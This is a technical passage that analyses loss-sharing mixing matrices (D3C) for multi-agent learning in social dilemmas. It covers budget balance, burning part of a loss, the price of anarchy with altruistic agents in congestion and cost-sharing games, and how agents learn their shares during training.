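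Under budget balance, the two agents' contributions are both above 1/2, both below it, or both equal to it. Agent 1 contributes more than 1/2 when A₂₁ > A₁₁. Because A₂₁ = 1 − A₂₂, this happens when A₁₁ + A₂₂ < 1. Agent 2 contributes more than 1/2 when A₁₂ > A₂₂, which is the same condition because A₁₂ = 1 − A₁₁. So the agents cannot reach (0.8, 0.2), though they can reach (0.5, 0.5).

To contribute 0.8, agent 1 would have to put four times as much weight on f₂ as on f₁, and agent 2 would have to do the same to contribute only 0.2. But under budget balance the weights on each loss add up to 1, so if one agent puts more weight on f₂ than on f₁, the other must put less weight on f₂ than on f₁.

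Agents can reach any pair of contributions strictly on the same side of 1/2. With r₁ = x₁/(1 − x₁) and r₂ = x₂/(1 − x₂), the own weights they need are

A₁₁ = (1 − r₂)/(1 − r₁r₂) and A₂₂ = (1 − r₁)/(1 − r₁r₂)

For (0.2, 0.4), the own weights are 0.4 and 0.9. Kwon and colleagues describe the matrix for each reachable target as unique, which is true except at (0.5, 0.5), where any two own weights that add up to 1 work.

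In this game, an outcome is efficient when x₁ + x₂ = 1, meaning that neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. Balanced sharing can reach only one of these outcomes, (0.5, 0.5), but if the agents can actually transfer losses, they don't need the others. For example, at (0.8, 0.2), agent 1 loses 1.28 and agent 2 loses 0.08. With own weights of 0.92 and 0.08, both agents contribute 0.5, and agent 1's loss falls to 0.92 while agent 2's stays at 0.08.

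The limit matters more when losses cannot be transferred between agents, as with drivers' delays, or when a designer wants something other than a low total. Kwon and colleagues have such goals in mind, including lower carbon emissions. They cite Kevin Roberts's 1979 theorem that an incentive-compatible mechanism can be guaranteed to optimise only weighted sums of the agents' own objectives. A coordinator could therefore aim for (0.8, 0.2) by weighting agent 2's loss four times as heavily as agent 1's. Under budget balance every loss counts equally, so two agents who share losses can't both adopt that objective.

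The nearest reachable outcomes lie next to (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2), each 0.3 away from the target. When Kwon and colleagues trained D3C agents on unreachable targets, the agents still came fairly close, though they missed by more when the target was further from the reachable region.

### Burning part of a loss

Money burning removes the limit because the rows no longer have to sum to one, so a designer can set each agent's weights separately. For any target, the following matrix works:

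| | to agent 1 | to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| loss of agent 1 | (1 − x₁)/2 | x₂/2 |
| loss of agent 2 | x₁/2 | (1 − x₂)/2 |

Each agent's weights are in the ratio that leads agent 1 to choose x₁ and agent 2 to choose x₂, and neither row sums to more than one. For (0.8, 0.2), the first row is 0.1 and 0.1, and the second is 0.4 and 0.4. Multiplying every entry by 1.25 makes the second row sum to one without changing either agent's choice. The first row then sums to 0.25, so three quarters of agent 1's loss is discarded. No matrix that leads to (0.8, 0.2) can discard a smaller fraction of it.

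The consequences of "burning" loss depend on what it means in practice. If the agents are programs that ignore part of a loss, nobody has to cover it, but the loss is still there. The agents' objectives add up to 0.40 at (0.8, 0.2), while the actual total is 1.36. If the transfers are real, someone outside the group has to take on the missing 0.96. Kwon and colleagues think whether to insist on budget balance depends on the application.

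When the goal is a low total loss, as it usually is, splitting losses evenly makes the best outcome stable without burning. Each agent then minimises the group's average loss, so none can gain by leaving the outcome where that average is lowest. This holds for any number of agents and any game that has a best outcome.

### Opponents and partners

Sharing is no help when the agents' interests are completely opposed. In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's loss is the other's gain, so f₂ = −f₁. Mixing turns the two losses into

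(A₁₁ − A₂₁)f₁ and (A₂₂ − A₁₂)f₂

Since each row sums to one, both brackets equal A₁₁ + A₂₂ − 1. Each agent therefore gets its original loss multiplied by the same number, and the game is still zero-sum. If the number is positive, the equilibria don't change. If it is zero, as under an even split, both agents are indifferent between all outcomes. If it is negative, each agent tries to make the other win.

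This is not a major drawback for resolving social dilemmas, because the total in a zero-sum game is always zero and cannot improve. Kwon and colleagues ask instead whether mixing could help learners find the equilibrium. Their example has losses of x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂, with an equilibrium at (0, 0). When both agents follow their gradients, they move at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so they circle it. With finite steps, they also drift outwards. For unmixed losses and a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step. A balanced matrix can change only the speed and direction of the circling, even if the matrix varies during training.

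A matrix that burns money can help, but only if it keeps adapting so that it always burns the gain of whichever agent is winning. When x₁x₂ is positive, agent 1 is losing. If the matrix burns agent 2's gain and splits agent 1's loss between them, both agents want to make x₁x₂ smaller, and they move towards the equilibrium. Once x₁x₂ turns negative, agent 2 is losing, and the same matrix pushes them away from the equilibrium.

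In many situations, agents have both partners and rivals. Gemp and colleagues simulated an election between two parties with two candidates each, in which candidates could harm their own party's chances by attacking each other in the primary. Candidates using D3C ended up dividing their losses almost equally within the party, with a weight of about 0.46 for each member and about 0.04 for each opponent. This resolved the dilemma within each party and left most of the competition between the parties in place.

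Mixing is also ineffective when the agents' interests coincide. If every agent has the same loss g, agent i's mixed loss is g multiplied by the sum of column i. A positive multiple of g ranks all outcomes just as g does, so the equilibria don't change. However, the column sums can differ from 1 even when every row sums to 1, and an agent with a larger column sum takes larger gradient steps. Kwon and colleagues' claim that balanced mixing has no effect at all in this case is therefore slightly too strong.

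### Stable good outcomes and stable bad ones

An even split can leave bad outcomes stable along with the best one. In the coordination game from the first section (10 each if both go left, 1 each if both go right, and nothing otherwise), both going right remains an equilibrium however much the agents share.

A payment for a particular action can make going left dominant, which sharing cannot do. Suppose that each agent pays the other 1.50 for going left. If the partner goes right, an agent earns 1.50 by going left and 1 by going right. If the partner goes left, the agent earns 10 by going left, because the two payments cancel out, and loses 1.50 by going right. The budget balances, but the agents have to know which action to reward.

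A game can have a bad equilibrium that agents rarely end up in. In this game, going left is better whenever the other agent goes left with a probability above 1/11. If both agents start with random probabilities of going left, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and follow their gradients at the same speed, they end up going right only if their starting probabilities add up to less than 2/11, which happens in about 1.7% of cases.

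The odds are much worse in Gemp and colleagues' two-agent game, which came up in the comparison with VCG. Each agent has two actions. The total loss is −0.75 if agent 1 takes the first action and agent 2 the second, −1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if both take the same action. Both agents minimise the average loss. Gemp and colleagues state that gradient descent from random starts ends at the worse optimum 3/7 of the time, and at the better one otherwise.

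That fraction is correct if one agent settles on its action before the other adjusts. Agent 1, for instance, prefers its first action whenever agent 2 takes its first action with probability below 3/7. If both adjust gradually at the same speed, they reach the worse optimum when agent 1's starting probability for its first action exceeds agent 2's by more than 1/7. These starting points form a triangle with area (6/7)²/2 = 18/49, so the agents end up at the worse optimum about 37% of the time.

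Unequal sharing changes this figure but not the equilibria. If agent 1 takes 90% of each agent's loss and agent 2 takes 10%, agent 1 adjusts nine times as fast as agent 2, and about 40% of starting points lead to the worse optimum.

### How altruism can make things worse

Sharing can also create bad equilibria that selfish agents would avoid. Suppose ten households split the cost of a 20-a-month heating system, so each pays 2. A system costing 1 a month would serve them all just as well. A selfish household would switch to it, paying 1 and saving 1, and the others would follow.

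But the first household to leave also raises the others' total bill from 18 to 20, because the old system still has to run. If the households share their losses equally enough, nobody wants to go first. In this example, they stay with the expensive system whenever the weight each puts on its own loss is below 2/11, or about 18%. Under an even split, they would stay however much the old system cost, because the first departure would always add 1 to the total cost and the savings come only when the last household leaves.

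Chen and colleagues use this kind of example to show that the price of anarchy in these cost-sharing games can be as high as n/(1 − α) for n agents. Here α is the altruism level from the previous section, which runs from 0 for selfish agents to 1 under an even split. With ten agents, the price of anarchy can reach 10 when they are selfish and 20 at α = 1/2, and it can grow without limit as α approaches 1.

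The increase is smaller for congestion games, in which the cost of a road or other resource depends on how many agents use it. When each road's travel time is a constant plus a fixed amount per car, the price of anarchy is at most

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

Caragiannis and colleagues proved this bound in 2010. It rises from 5/2 for selfish drivers to 3 for fully altruistic ones.

We can check the value of 3 directly. If a road takes one minute per car, x cars spend x² minutes on it in total. One more car adds 2x + 1 minutes, and a car that leaves saves 2x − 1. At an equilibrium of full altruists, no driver can lower the total by switching to the route it has in the best arrangement. So the time it would add on that route is at least as much as the time it would save on its present one. If y is the number of cars on a road in the best arrangement, adding these inequalities for all drivers gives

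Σ y(2x + 1) ≥ Σ x(2x − 1)

where both sums run over all roads. Rearranging gives

Σ x² ≤ Σ [y(2x + 1) + x − x²]

For whole numbers of cars, the bracket is largest when x is y or y + 1, where it equals y² + 2y. This is never more than 3y², so the total time at equilibrium is at most three times the lowest possible total. The argument also covers slower roads, since a road that takes two minutes per car is equivalent to two one-minute roads in a row. A similar substitution handles the constant part.

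An example from Chen and colleagues shows that the bound is exact. At α = 1, it has three drivers, three main roads that take two minutes per car, and three side roads that take one minute per car. Each driver has two possible routes:

| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main 1, side 1 | Main 2, main 3, side 2 |
| 2 | Main 2, side 2 | Main 3, main 1, side 3 |
| 3 | Main 3, side 3 | Main 1, main 2, side 1 |

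If all three drivers take their short routes, they share no roads, and each needs 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If all three take their long routes, every main road carries two cars, and each driver needs 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes, for a total of 27.

Suppose everyone is on the long routes and driver 1 switches to the short one. Driver 1 now shares main 1 with both other drivers and side 1 with driver 3, so its trip takes 6 + 2 = 8 minutes. That is a minute less than before, but driver 3's trip takes a minute more. A selfish driver would switch to save the minute. Driver 2 can then cut its time from 9 minutes to 5, and driver 3 can cut its time from 10 to 3. A full altruist has no reason to take the first step, because the total would still be 27 minutes.

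The short route is dominant for selfish drivers in this network, so they always reach the best outcome. Altruism makes the bad outcome stable. Full altruists are indifferent about switching, but a small change to the network gives them a reason to stay on the long routes. If the main roads take 1.5 minutes per car, the first driver to switch saves half a minute but adds a full minute to the others' time. Drivers who keep less than half of the weight on their own time would then stay on the long routes and spend 21 minutes in total, although 7.5 would be possible.

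*Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* says such findings suggest that altruism can harm society, but they support that conclusion only for the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a class. In the three-driver network, the best outcome is also an equilibrium at every level of altruism, and drivers who can talk could agree to switch together.

### Where altruism helps

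Chen and colleagues also study the price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium, rather than the worst, with the best possible outcome. For congestion games in which travel times grow linearly, their upper bound on this ratio is 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as altruism increases. Altruists reject some changes that selfish agents would make, so more arrangements can be stable, both better and worse ones. The table gives their main results and two bounds from Caragiannis and colleagues. Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 2.93 for ten agents.

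| Type of game | Equilibrium | Bound | Selfish agents | Full altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | Worst | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Linear congestion | Best | 2/(1 + α) | 2 | 1 |
| Linear congestion, each agent picks one road from the same set | Worst without randomising | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1 |
| Cost sharing | Worst | n/(1 − α) | n | No limit |
| Cost sharing | Best | (1 − α)Hₙ + α | Hₙ | 1 |
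| Utility games, in which added resources bring diminishing benefits | Worst | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The third row shows that altruism can improve even the worst equilibrium when the choices are simple. Suppose two drivers can each choose between a road that always takes 2 minutes and one that takes 1 minute per car. If both take the second road, each needs 2 minutes, and neither gains by switching alone. Their total is 4 minutes, but it would be 3 if they split up. A driver who cares at all about the other will switch, because their own time stays the same and the other driver saves a minute. That one switch reaches the optimum, so neither driver has to wait for the other to move.

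This guarantee covers only drivers who do not randomise. Suppose two drivers each toss a coin to choose between two identical roads, where travel time is one minute per car on the road. They choose the same road half the time, so their total travel time averages 3 minutes, compared with 2 if they always take different roads. Neither driver, however altruistic, can lower this average by committing to one road while the other still tosses a coin. With more drivers and equally many roads, the ratio of the average total to the best possible total approaches 2.

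The Braess network from the first section is another favourable case. The four drivers' total time falls with each full altruist added, from 320 minutes with none to 295 with one, 270 with two, 265 with three and 260 with all four.

Mixed populations can do much worse than this. If some agents are completely selfish and others are full altruists, Chen and colleagues' general bound for linear congestion games rises to 7, although they give no example that reaches it. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies such mixtures when traffic is so heavy that a single driver has a negligible effect. For networks of roads joined end to end or side by side (series-parallel networks), it compares the worst congestion in a mixed population with the congestion if everyone were selfish. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half of the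 traffic is altruistic, and it vanishes as the altruistic fraction approaches zero or one. It is also greater when delays rise more steeply with traffic.

Brown's bound is tight, so altruism does cause this much harm in some series-parallel networks, and an improvement can't be guaranteed without further conditions. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) claims the opposite in its title for the same family of networks.

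Budget-balanced sharing can produce populations very close to the ones Brown describes. In the game with quadratic losses, suppose agent 1 passes 99% of its loss to agent 2, which keeps all of its own. Agent 1 bears none of agent 2's loss and contributes nothing, while agent 2 weighs both losses almost equally and contributes just under 1/2. Sharing in which some agents pass on their losses and others absorb them therefore carries the risks of partial altruism, even though every row sums to one.

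A player can also benefit from being the only altruist. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) considers players who each control a large part of the traffic, so the others have to respond to what any one player does. In its examples, one player's altruism greatly increases that player's own payoff at equilibrium.

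## Learning the shares during training

D3C agents adjust their shares while they learn how to act, so nobody has to know the payoffs in advance. They decide when to share more using a criterion that Gemp and colleagues derived from the price of anarchy.

### Why change the losses

One alternative is to leave the losses alone and make the agents better at anticipating one another. In methods such as LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent predicts how its choices will affect what the others learn. Gemp and colleagues give a game in which this does not help. Two agents each choose a number between 0 and 1, and their losses are

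f₁ = x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ)

f₂ = x₂² + 1/(x₁² + κ)

where κ is a small positive constant. Each agent does best by choosing 0, whatever the other does. With κ = 0.1, each then loses 10, although each would lose only 1.9 if both chose about 0.95. Foresight makes no difference, because agent 1's choice has no effect on what is best for agent 2. Gemp and colleagues give the price of anarchy as 1/κ, which would be 10 here, but that is each agent's loss at the equilibrium. The ratio is 10/1.9, or about 5.3.

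D3C changes the losses that the agents minimise. In principle, it looks for the mixing matrix A that minimises

(price of anarchy of the mixed game) + ν Σᵢ (−ln Aᵢᵢ)

As before, the weights must be non-negative and each row must sum to one. The second term penalises agents for moving away from selfish weights, and ν scales this penalty. Before scaling, an agent's penalty is 0.01 when its own weight is 0.99 and 0.69 when its own weight is 0.5, and it grows without limit as that weight approaches zero.

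Minimising the first term directly is impractical, because the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible outcome can both be very hard to find in a large game. The agents would also have to find the worst equilibrium again for every matrix they considered.

### Smooth games

It is sometimes possible to bound the price of anarchy without finding any equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, identifies the condition that makes this work. Let Cᵢ be agent i's loss and C the total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

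Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s)

The left side is the sum of each agent's loss when it switches from its choice in s to its choice in s* while everyone else stays at s. The inequality therefore limits how much the others' choices can harm an agent that switches alone.

Now let s be a Nash equilibrium and s* the best outcome. At an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the sum on the left. This gives

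C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s)

and, as long as λ is positive and μ is below 1,

C(s)/C(s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ)

Roughgarden shows that λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work for roads where travel time is a constant plus a fixed amount per car. The main step is the inequality y(z + 1) ≤ (5y² + z²)/3, which holds for whole numbers y and z. Here y is the number of cars on a road in the best arrangement, and z is the number at equilibrium. The bound is then (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2, the value for selfish drivers in the previous section.

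Roughgarden's condition has to hold for every pair of outcomes, whether or not either is an equilibrium. The bound therefore also applies to the long-run average total loss of agents that never settle into an equilibrium, provided that none of them could have done noticeably better by sticking to one fixed choice throughout. This guarantee would be useful for learning agents, but they usually don't know enough about the game to prove that the condition holds for all of it.

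### The price of anarchy of a single step

Gemp and colleagues make the problem manageable by looking only at the next step of learning, in which each agent changes its strategy slightly in the direction that lowers its own mixed loss fastest (a gradient step). They treat the agents as if they could choose only strategies on the short line between where they are now and where this step will take them. The local price of anarchy is the total loss at the worst equilibrium on that line, divided by the lowest total loss on it.

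If the step is short enough, the equilibrium is at the far end of the line, because each agent lowers its own loss by moving all the way there. But the agents all move at once, and each agent's loss also depends on what the others do, so the total loss can still rise.

In the game with quadratic losses from the previous section, f₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² and f₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)², suppose that two selfish agents both contribute 0.4 and therefore lose 0.52 each. Each can lower its loss by contributing less, and with a step size of 0.01 both move to 0.392. Each agent gains from its own reduction but loses more from the other's, so both losses rise to about 0.5233. The local price of anarchy is 0.5233/0.52, or about 1.006. The global price of anarchy is higher, at 2, because it uses the losses at the selfish equilibrium, which the agents have not yet reached.

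We can find the bound by applying the smoothness condition to the strategies before and after the step. Write mᵢ for agent i's mixed loss before the step and mᵢ′ for its mixed loss afterwards. If agent i alone went back to its old strategy, its loss would rise by some amount aᵢ, because its own step had helped it. The condition becomes

Σ(mᵢ′ + aᵢ) ≤ λΣmᵢ + μΣmᵢ′

and rearranging gives

λ/(1 − μ) ≥ Σmᵢ′/Σmᵢ + Σaᵢ/((1 − μ)Σmᵢ)

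The first term on the right is the ratio of the new total to the old one. The second is a safety margin that shrinks as 1 − μ grows. An agent does not know the group's totals when it chooses its weights, but the ratio of the totals can't exceed the largest ratio for any single agent. Each agent can therefore estimate its own value,

ρᵢ = 1 + Δt · max(0, (dmᵢ/dt)/mᵢ + ‖∇ᵢmᵢ‖²/(μ̄mᵢ))

and the largest of these values bounds the local price of anarchy for the group. The terms are as follows:

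- Δt is the step size, which has to be small enough for straight-line approximations of the losses to hold.
- dmᵢ/dt is the rate at which agent i's mixed loss changes when all the agents move together. Dividing it by mᵢ turns it into a proportional rate.
- ∇ᵢmᵢ is the slope of agent i's mixed loss with respect to its own strategy. Its squared length times Δt is approximately aᵢ.
- μ̄ is the largest value that the user allows for 1 − μ. (Gemp and colleagues' theorem describes it as a bound on μ itself, but their proof uses it as a bound on 1 − μ.)
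- The maximum with zero is there because a price of anarchy can't be less than 1.

As μ̄ grows, the safety margin disappears, and the bound becomes 1 plus the largest proportional rise in any agent's mixed loss. If no agent's mixed loss rises, the bound is 1.

This bound is exact when all the losses rise in the same proportion, as they do for the two agents who contribute 0.4, but it can be much too high otherwise. If one agent's loss falls from 100 to 90 while another's rises from 1 to 2, the total falls from 101 to 92, so the local price of anarchy is 1, but the bound is 2 because one loss has doubled. D3C would then have the second agent change its weights even though the group is doing better. This is a reasonable way to protect individual agents, but it goes beyond reducing the total loss.

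Gemp and colleagues also derive a bound for a designer who wants to reduce the largest loss instead of the total. This bound depends on the worst-off agent's loss, so it doesn't split into separate values that the agents can estimate on their own.

### From the bound to a rule

The proportional rate makes sense only for positive losses. Like the price of anarchy itself, it also changes when we add a constant to every loss. Gemp and colleagues therefore stop dividing by mᵢ and replace the safety margin with a constant, ε. Each agent adjusts its row of the matrix to reduce

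max(0, dmᵢ/dt + ε)

With ε = 0, the agent keeps its weights while the mixed loss is falling. When the loss rises, it changes its weights in the direction that would slow the rise most.

In the earlier example of two selfish agents that contribute 0.4, agent 1's loss is rising at 0.32 per unit of time. The table shows what happens if agent 1 passes 10% of its loss to agent 2, or takes on 10% of agent 2's loss instead.

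| | Agent 1's mixed loss | Rate of rise, mixed loss | Rate of rise, original loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Agent 1 passes on 10% of its loss | 0.468 | 0.216 | 0.24 |
| Agent 1 takes on 10% of agent 2's loss | 0.572 | 0.344 | 0.32 |

Passing on loss helps agent 1 in two ways. Agent 2 now bears part of f₁ and reduces its contribution more slowly, so f₁ rises at a rate of 0.24 instead of 0.32. Agent 1 also bears only 90% of f₁, so its mixed loss rises at a rate of 0.216.

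The second effect would occur even if agent 2 ignored its new share. Dividing by the mixed loss would have cancelled this effect, because an agent that keeps 90% of a loss also keeps 90% of its rise, so the ratio of the two stays the same. Gemp and colleagues drop the division, which gives agents some reason to shift a rising loss onto others just to be rid of it.

Gemp and colleagues describe the direction of these transfers as a choice between "stealing" and "altruism". In D3C, each agent decides who will bear its losses, and passing on a loss amounts to stealing reward from someone else. The recipient gets a reason to help, but the agent that passes on the loss can force the transfer. Under altruism, each agent decides whose losses to take on. Gemp and colleagues tried this in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma but dropped it because it did not significantly lower the price of anarchy.

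The last row of the table suggests why. An agent that takes on a loss is immediately worse off, so the exchange benefits it only if what it learns from the other agent's loss reduces its own loss by more than the amount it took on. Here agent 1 contributes more than it otherwise would, which mainly benefits agent 2, while agent 1's own mixed loss rises faster than before, so an agent following D3C's rule would not make this exchange.

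### Why agents judge their weights by the mixed loss

D3C agents choose their weights to improve their mixed losses. Without real transfers, however, a selfish agent would want to choose its weights to improve its original loss. Gemp and colleagues also tested this approach, again in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It lowered the price of anarchy with 2 players but failed with 3, 5 and 10.

They don't explain the failure, but the mathematics suggests a possible reason. The rate at which agent i's original loss changes depends on its own row only through

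−Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ‖∇ⱼfᵢ‖²

where ∇ⱼfᵢ is the slope of agent i's loss with respect to agent j's strategy. This expression is linear in the weights, so it is lowest when agent i gives its whole loss to whichever agent affects that loss most. In the quadratic game, which is the two-player version of the same dilemma, the slopes are equally steep when both agents contribute 1/2. The pull towards sharing therefore balances the pull towards keeping at the best outcome.

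With three players, the same pull can lead to a higher total loss than selfishness does. In this version of the dilemma, each player decides how far to cooperate with each of the others, and wants them to cooperate with it and defect against each other. The total loss is 6 if everyone is selfish and 4 at best. If player 1 gives its whole loss to player 2, player 2 to player 3, and player 3 to player 1, each player cooperates fully with one other and ignores the third, and the total loss is 9. We can't tell whether the failed runs ended up like this, but nothing stops agents that judge their weights by their original losses from reaching such an extreme.

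When an agent uses its mixed loss to learn its shares, giving away more of its original loss makes that loss a smaller part of what the agent is trying to reduce, so it has less incentive to give away still more. D3C's success in larger groups may therefore depend on agents using the mixed loss as their standard, which a selfish agent would not have chosen.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Gemp and colleagues compare their rule to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for repeated games also known as Pavlov. An agent using this strategy switches its choice only after a loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, we can count payoffs of 3 and 4 as wins and 0 and 1 as losses. Two such agents keep cooperating once they both start. If one defects by mistake, it earns 4 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

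Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found that players can move from full defection to cooperation sustained by Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. For this to happen, players must give up little by cooperating and be sufficiently unsure of one another's strategies because they have seen only some of the moves.

Gemp and colleagues also cite earlier work in which win-stay, lose-shift outperformed tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. Such comparisons depend heavily on the opponents. Against an agent that always defects, win-stay, lose-shift switches every round because payoffs of 0 and 1 both count as losses. It therefore cooperates half the time without any benefit. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports thousands of computer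 tournaments with 195 strategies, none of which did well across diverse environments.

D3C also resembles win-stay, lose-shift less than it seems to. D3C changes an agent's weights rather than its action and, more importantly, responds to whether the loss is getting better or worse rather than to how good the payoff is. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents escape mutual defection because they treat a payoff of 1 as too low and switch. Two D3C agents with ε = 0 would keep their weights and go on defecting, because their losses had not risen.

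### When falling losses mislead

A local price of anarchy of 1 means only that the next step does not raise the total loss. Suppose the two selfish agents in the quadratic game start with contributions of 0.8, where each loses 0.68. Both losses fall as the contributions drop towards 0.5, so the local price stays at 1 even though the agents are heading for the equilibrium at 0, where each loses 1. The agents adjust their weights only once the contributions fall below 0.5 and the losses start to rise.

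If the agents have already reached the bad equilibrium, neither changes its contribution, so neither loss changes. The local price is then 1, although the global price is 2, and with ε = 0 the agents never update their weights. The same is true at any outcome where the agents have settled, good or bad. Gemp and colleagues argue in D3C's favour that agents who have converged to the best outcome stop changing their weights when ε = 0.

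The agents can also stop partway. Suppose their contributions have dropped to 0.4 by the time their own weights have fallen to 0.6. As the previous section showed, 0.4 is the equilibrium for those weights, so the agents stop there, with a total loss 4% above the minimum. How close they get to the minimum depends on how quickly they adjust their weights compared with their contributions.

A positive ε solves these problems when the agents can calculate exact gradients, because each agent is then satisfied only if its loss is falling at a rate of at least ε. At the selfish equilibrium, the losses are not falling, so each agent looks for a change that would make them fall. Agent 1 finds that giving agent 2 a share in f₁ would lead agent 2 to contribute more, so it starts to do this. In this game, both agents then adjust their weights until their own weights reach 1/2. Neither contribution then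 affects either mixed loss, to a first approximation, so the agents have no reason to change their weights further, whatever the value of ε.

Gemp and colleagues also prove that, for some games, the strategies settle at a single Nash equilibrium under any fixed weights. The proof requires that each agent's loss is convex, that each variable affects the slope in its own direction more than all the others combined, and that the strategies are unconstrained. This supports the idea that agents can adapt to a new mixture. But the proof doesn't cover weights that change at the same time as the strategies, and the equilibrium need not be a good one.

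### Learning from trials

To calculate an exact gradient, an agent has to know how its weights will affect the others' learning, and how that will affect its own loss. Agents that learn by trial and error know only the rewards. D3C has a second version for them, in which each agent tries out slightly different weights and observes what happens to its return, the total reward from an episode of play with later rewards discounted. Each agent repeats the following steps:

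1. It draws a random direction and shifts the logarithms of its weights a short distance that way. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.
2. It keeps these trial weights for a random number of training steps. In each training step, the agents play, broadcast their rewards to one another, and train on their mixed rewards.
3. It subtracts its average return in this trial from its average return in the previous one, divides the difference by the number of training steps, and adds ε. If the result is negative, it uses zero.
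4. It discards the trial weights and moves its earlier weights in the opposite direction to the trial. The result of step 3 determines how far it goes.

Gemp and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't specify whether the return in step 3 counts mixed or original rewards, but their derivation requires mixed ones.

With ε = 0, an agent learns only from trials that lower its return. After such a trial, it moves away from the weights it has just tried. If its return rises, it "stays" by going back to its earlier weights, even though the trial weights may have caused the improvement. The next trial may then look like a failure simply because the previous one raised the return.

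The agents run their trials at the same time, so an agent's return may change because another agent has altered its weights or because the policies have improved. Random trial lengths keep the trials from always starting and ending together, but an agent still needs many trials to separate its own effect from that of the other agents.

In one update with two agents, agent 1 starts with a weight of 0.99 on its own reward and gives 0.01 to agent 2. The random direction is (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Gemp and colleagues multiply the direction by 0.1, so the logarithms of the weights change by −0.06 and 0.08. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, agent 1 gives agent 2 about 0.0115 instead of 0.01.

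Suppose agent 1 keeps these weights for eight training steps and its average return is 42, down from 50 in the previous trial. With ε = 0, the result of step 3 is (50 − 42)/8 = 1. The learning rate is 0.001, so agent 1 adds 0.0006 to the logarithm of its own weight and subtracts 0.0008 from the logarithm of the other. The share for agent 2 falls from 1% to 0.9986%. If the average return had risen to 58, step 3 would have given −1, which counts as zero, and agent 1 would have kept its weights.

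### What happens when ε is 100

Gemp and colleagues set ε to 0 in a small game called Trust-Your-Brother and to 100 in three larger games: Coins, HarvestPatch and Cleanup, which came up earlier. In Coins, two agents can pick up coins of either type, but when one takes a coin of the other's type, the other loses 2. In HarvestPatch, agents have to avoid stripping patches of apples. The table shows how setting ε to 100 changes the worked example.

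| Average return | Share for agent 2 with ε = 0 | Share for agent 2 with ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50 to 42 | 0.9986% | 0.869% |
| Rises from 50 to 58 | 1% | 0.872% |

With ε = 100, agent 1 moves away from the trial weights by almost the same amount in both cases. It would keep its old weights only if its average return rose by at least 100 per training step. Trials lasted 5 to 10 steps, so the return would have had to rise by at least 500.

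Such a rise was impossible in Coins, so the "stay" part of the rule never operated there. An agent's reward at any moment is between −2 and 1. Gemp and colleagues discounted each later reward by a further 2%, so all the rewards in an episode are worth at most 50 times a single reward, and an agent's own return is between −100 and 50. Even if one agent bore the full rewards of both, its mixed return would be between −200 and 100 and could rise by at most 300. The "stay" part could not have operated in Cleanup either if an apple is worth 1, an agent can eat only one at a time, and there are no other rewards or penalties, because the combined return of all five agents would then be between 0 and 250.

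The updates are still meaningful. Opposite directions are equally likely, so the effect of the constant 100 averages out to zero over many trials, and the agents tend to move away from weights that precede a fall in return and towards weights that precede a rise. This may be an advantage, since the agents now learn from success as well as failure. But the method is then an ordinary search for weights that improve returns, and the comparison to win-stay, lose-shift no longer applies.

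Much of the weights' movement under this method is random. In the worked example, the change in return accounts for only about 1% of the update, and the direction of the trial determines the rest. Gemp and colleagues also prevent the logarithm of any weight from falling below −5 in an update, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.0067. An agent that starts with an own weight of 0.99 can therefore share much more but can barely become more selfish.

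Random changes to its weights will eventually lead such an agent to share. With two agents, the logarithm of the ratio between an agent's two weights has to fall from about 4.6 to 0 for an even split, and each update typically changes it by about 0.1. As a rough estimate, an agent that ignored its returns altogether would first reach an even split after about 2,500 trials.

In groups of five, some sharing happens even sooner. In Cleanup, each agent starts by giving each of the other four 0.25% of its reward, a share below the lower limit. The first update raises each of these shares to about 0.66%, whatever the result of the trial, so the agent's own weight falls from 99% to about 97.3%.

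The penalty for sharing was too small to counteract this. Gemp and colleagues write that they set ν to zero in every game except Coins, where it was 0.00001, but their list of settings gives 0.000001 for all three larger games. At either nonzero value, the penalty contributes millions of times less to an update than ε does.

If these agents end up sharing and earning more, it is therefore unclear how much they learned from their returns. In a social dilemma, sharing can raise the group's total even when agents arrive at it by chance. Comparing these agents with ones whose weights drift at random, with the same step size and limits, would help separate learning from chance, but Gemp and colleagues do not report this comparison.

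## Testing learned sharing in simulated dilemmas

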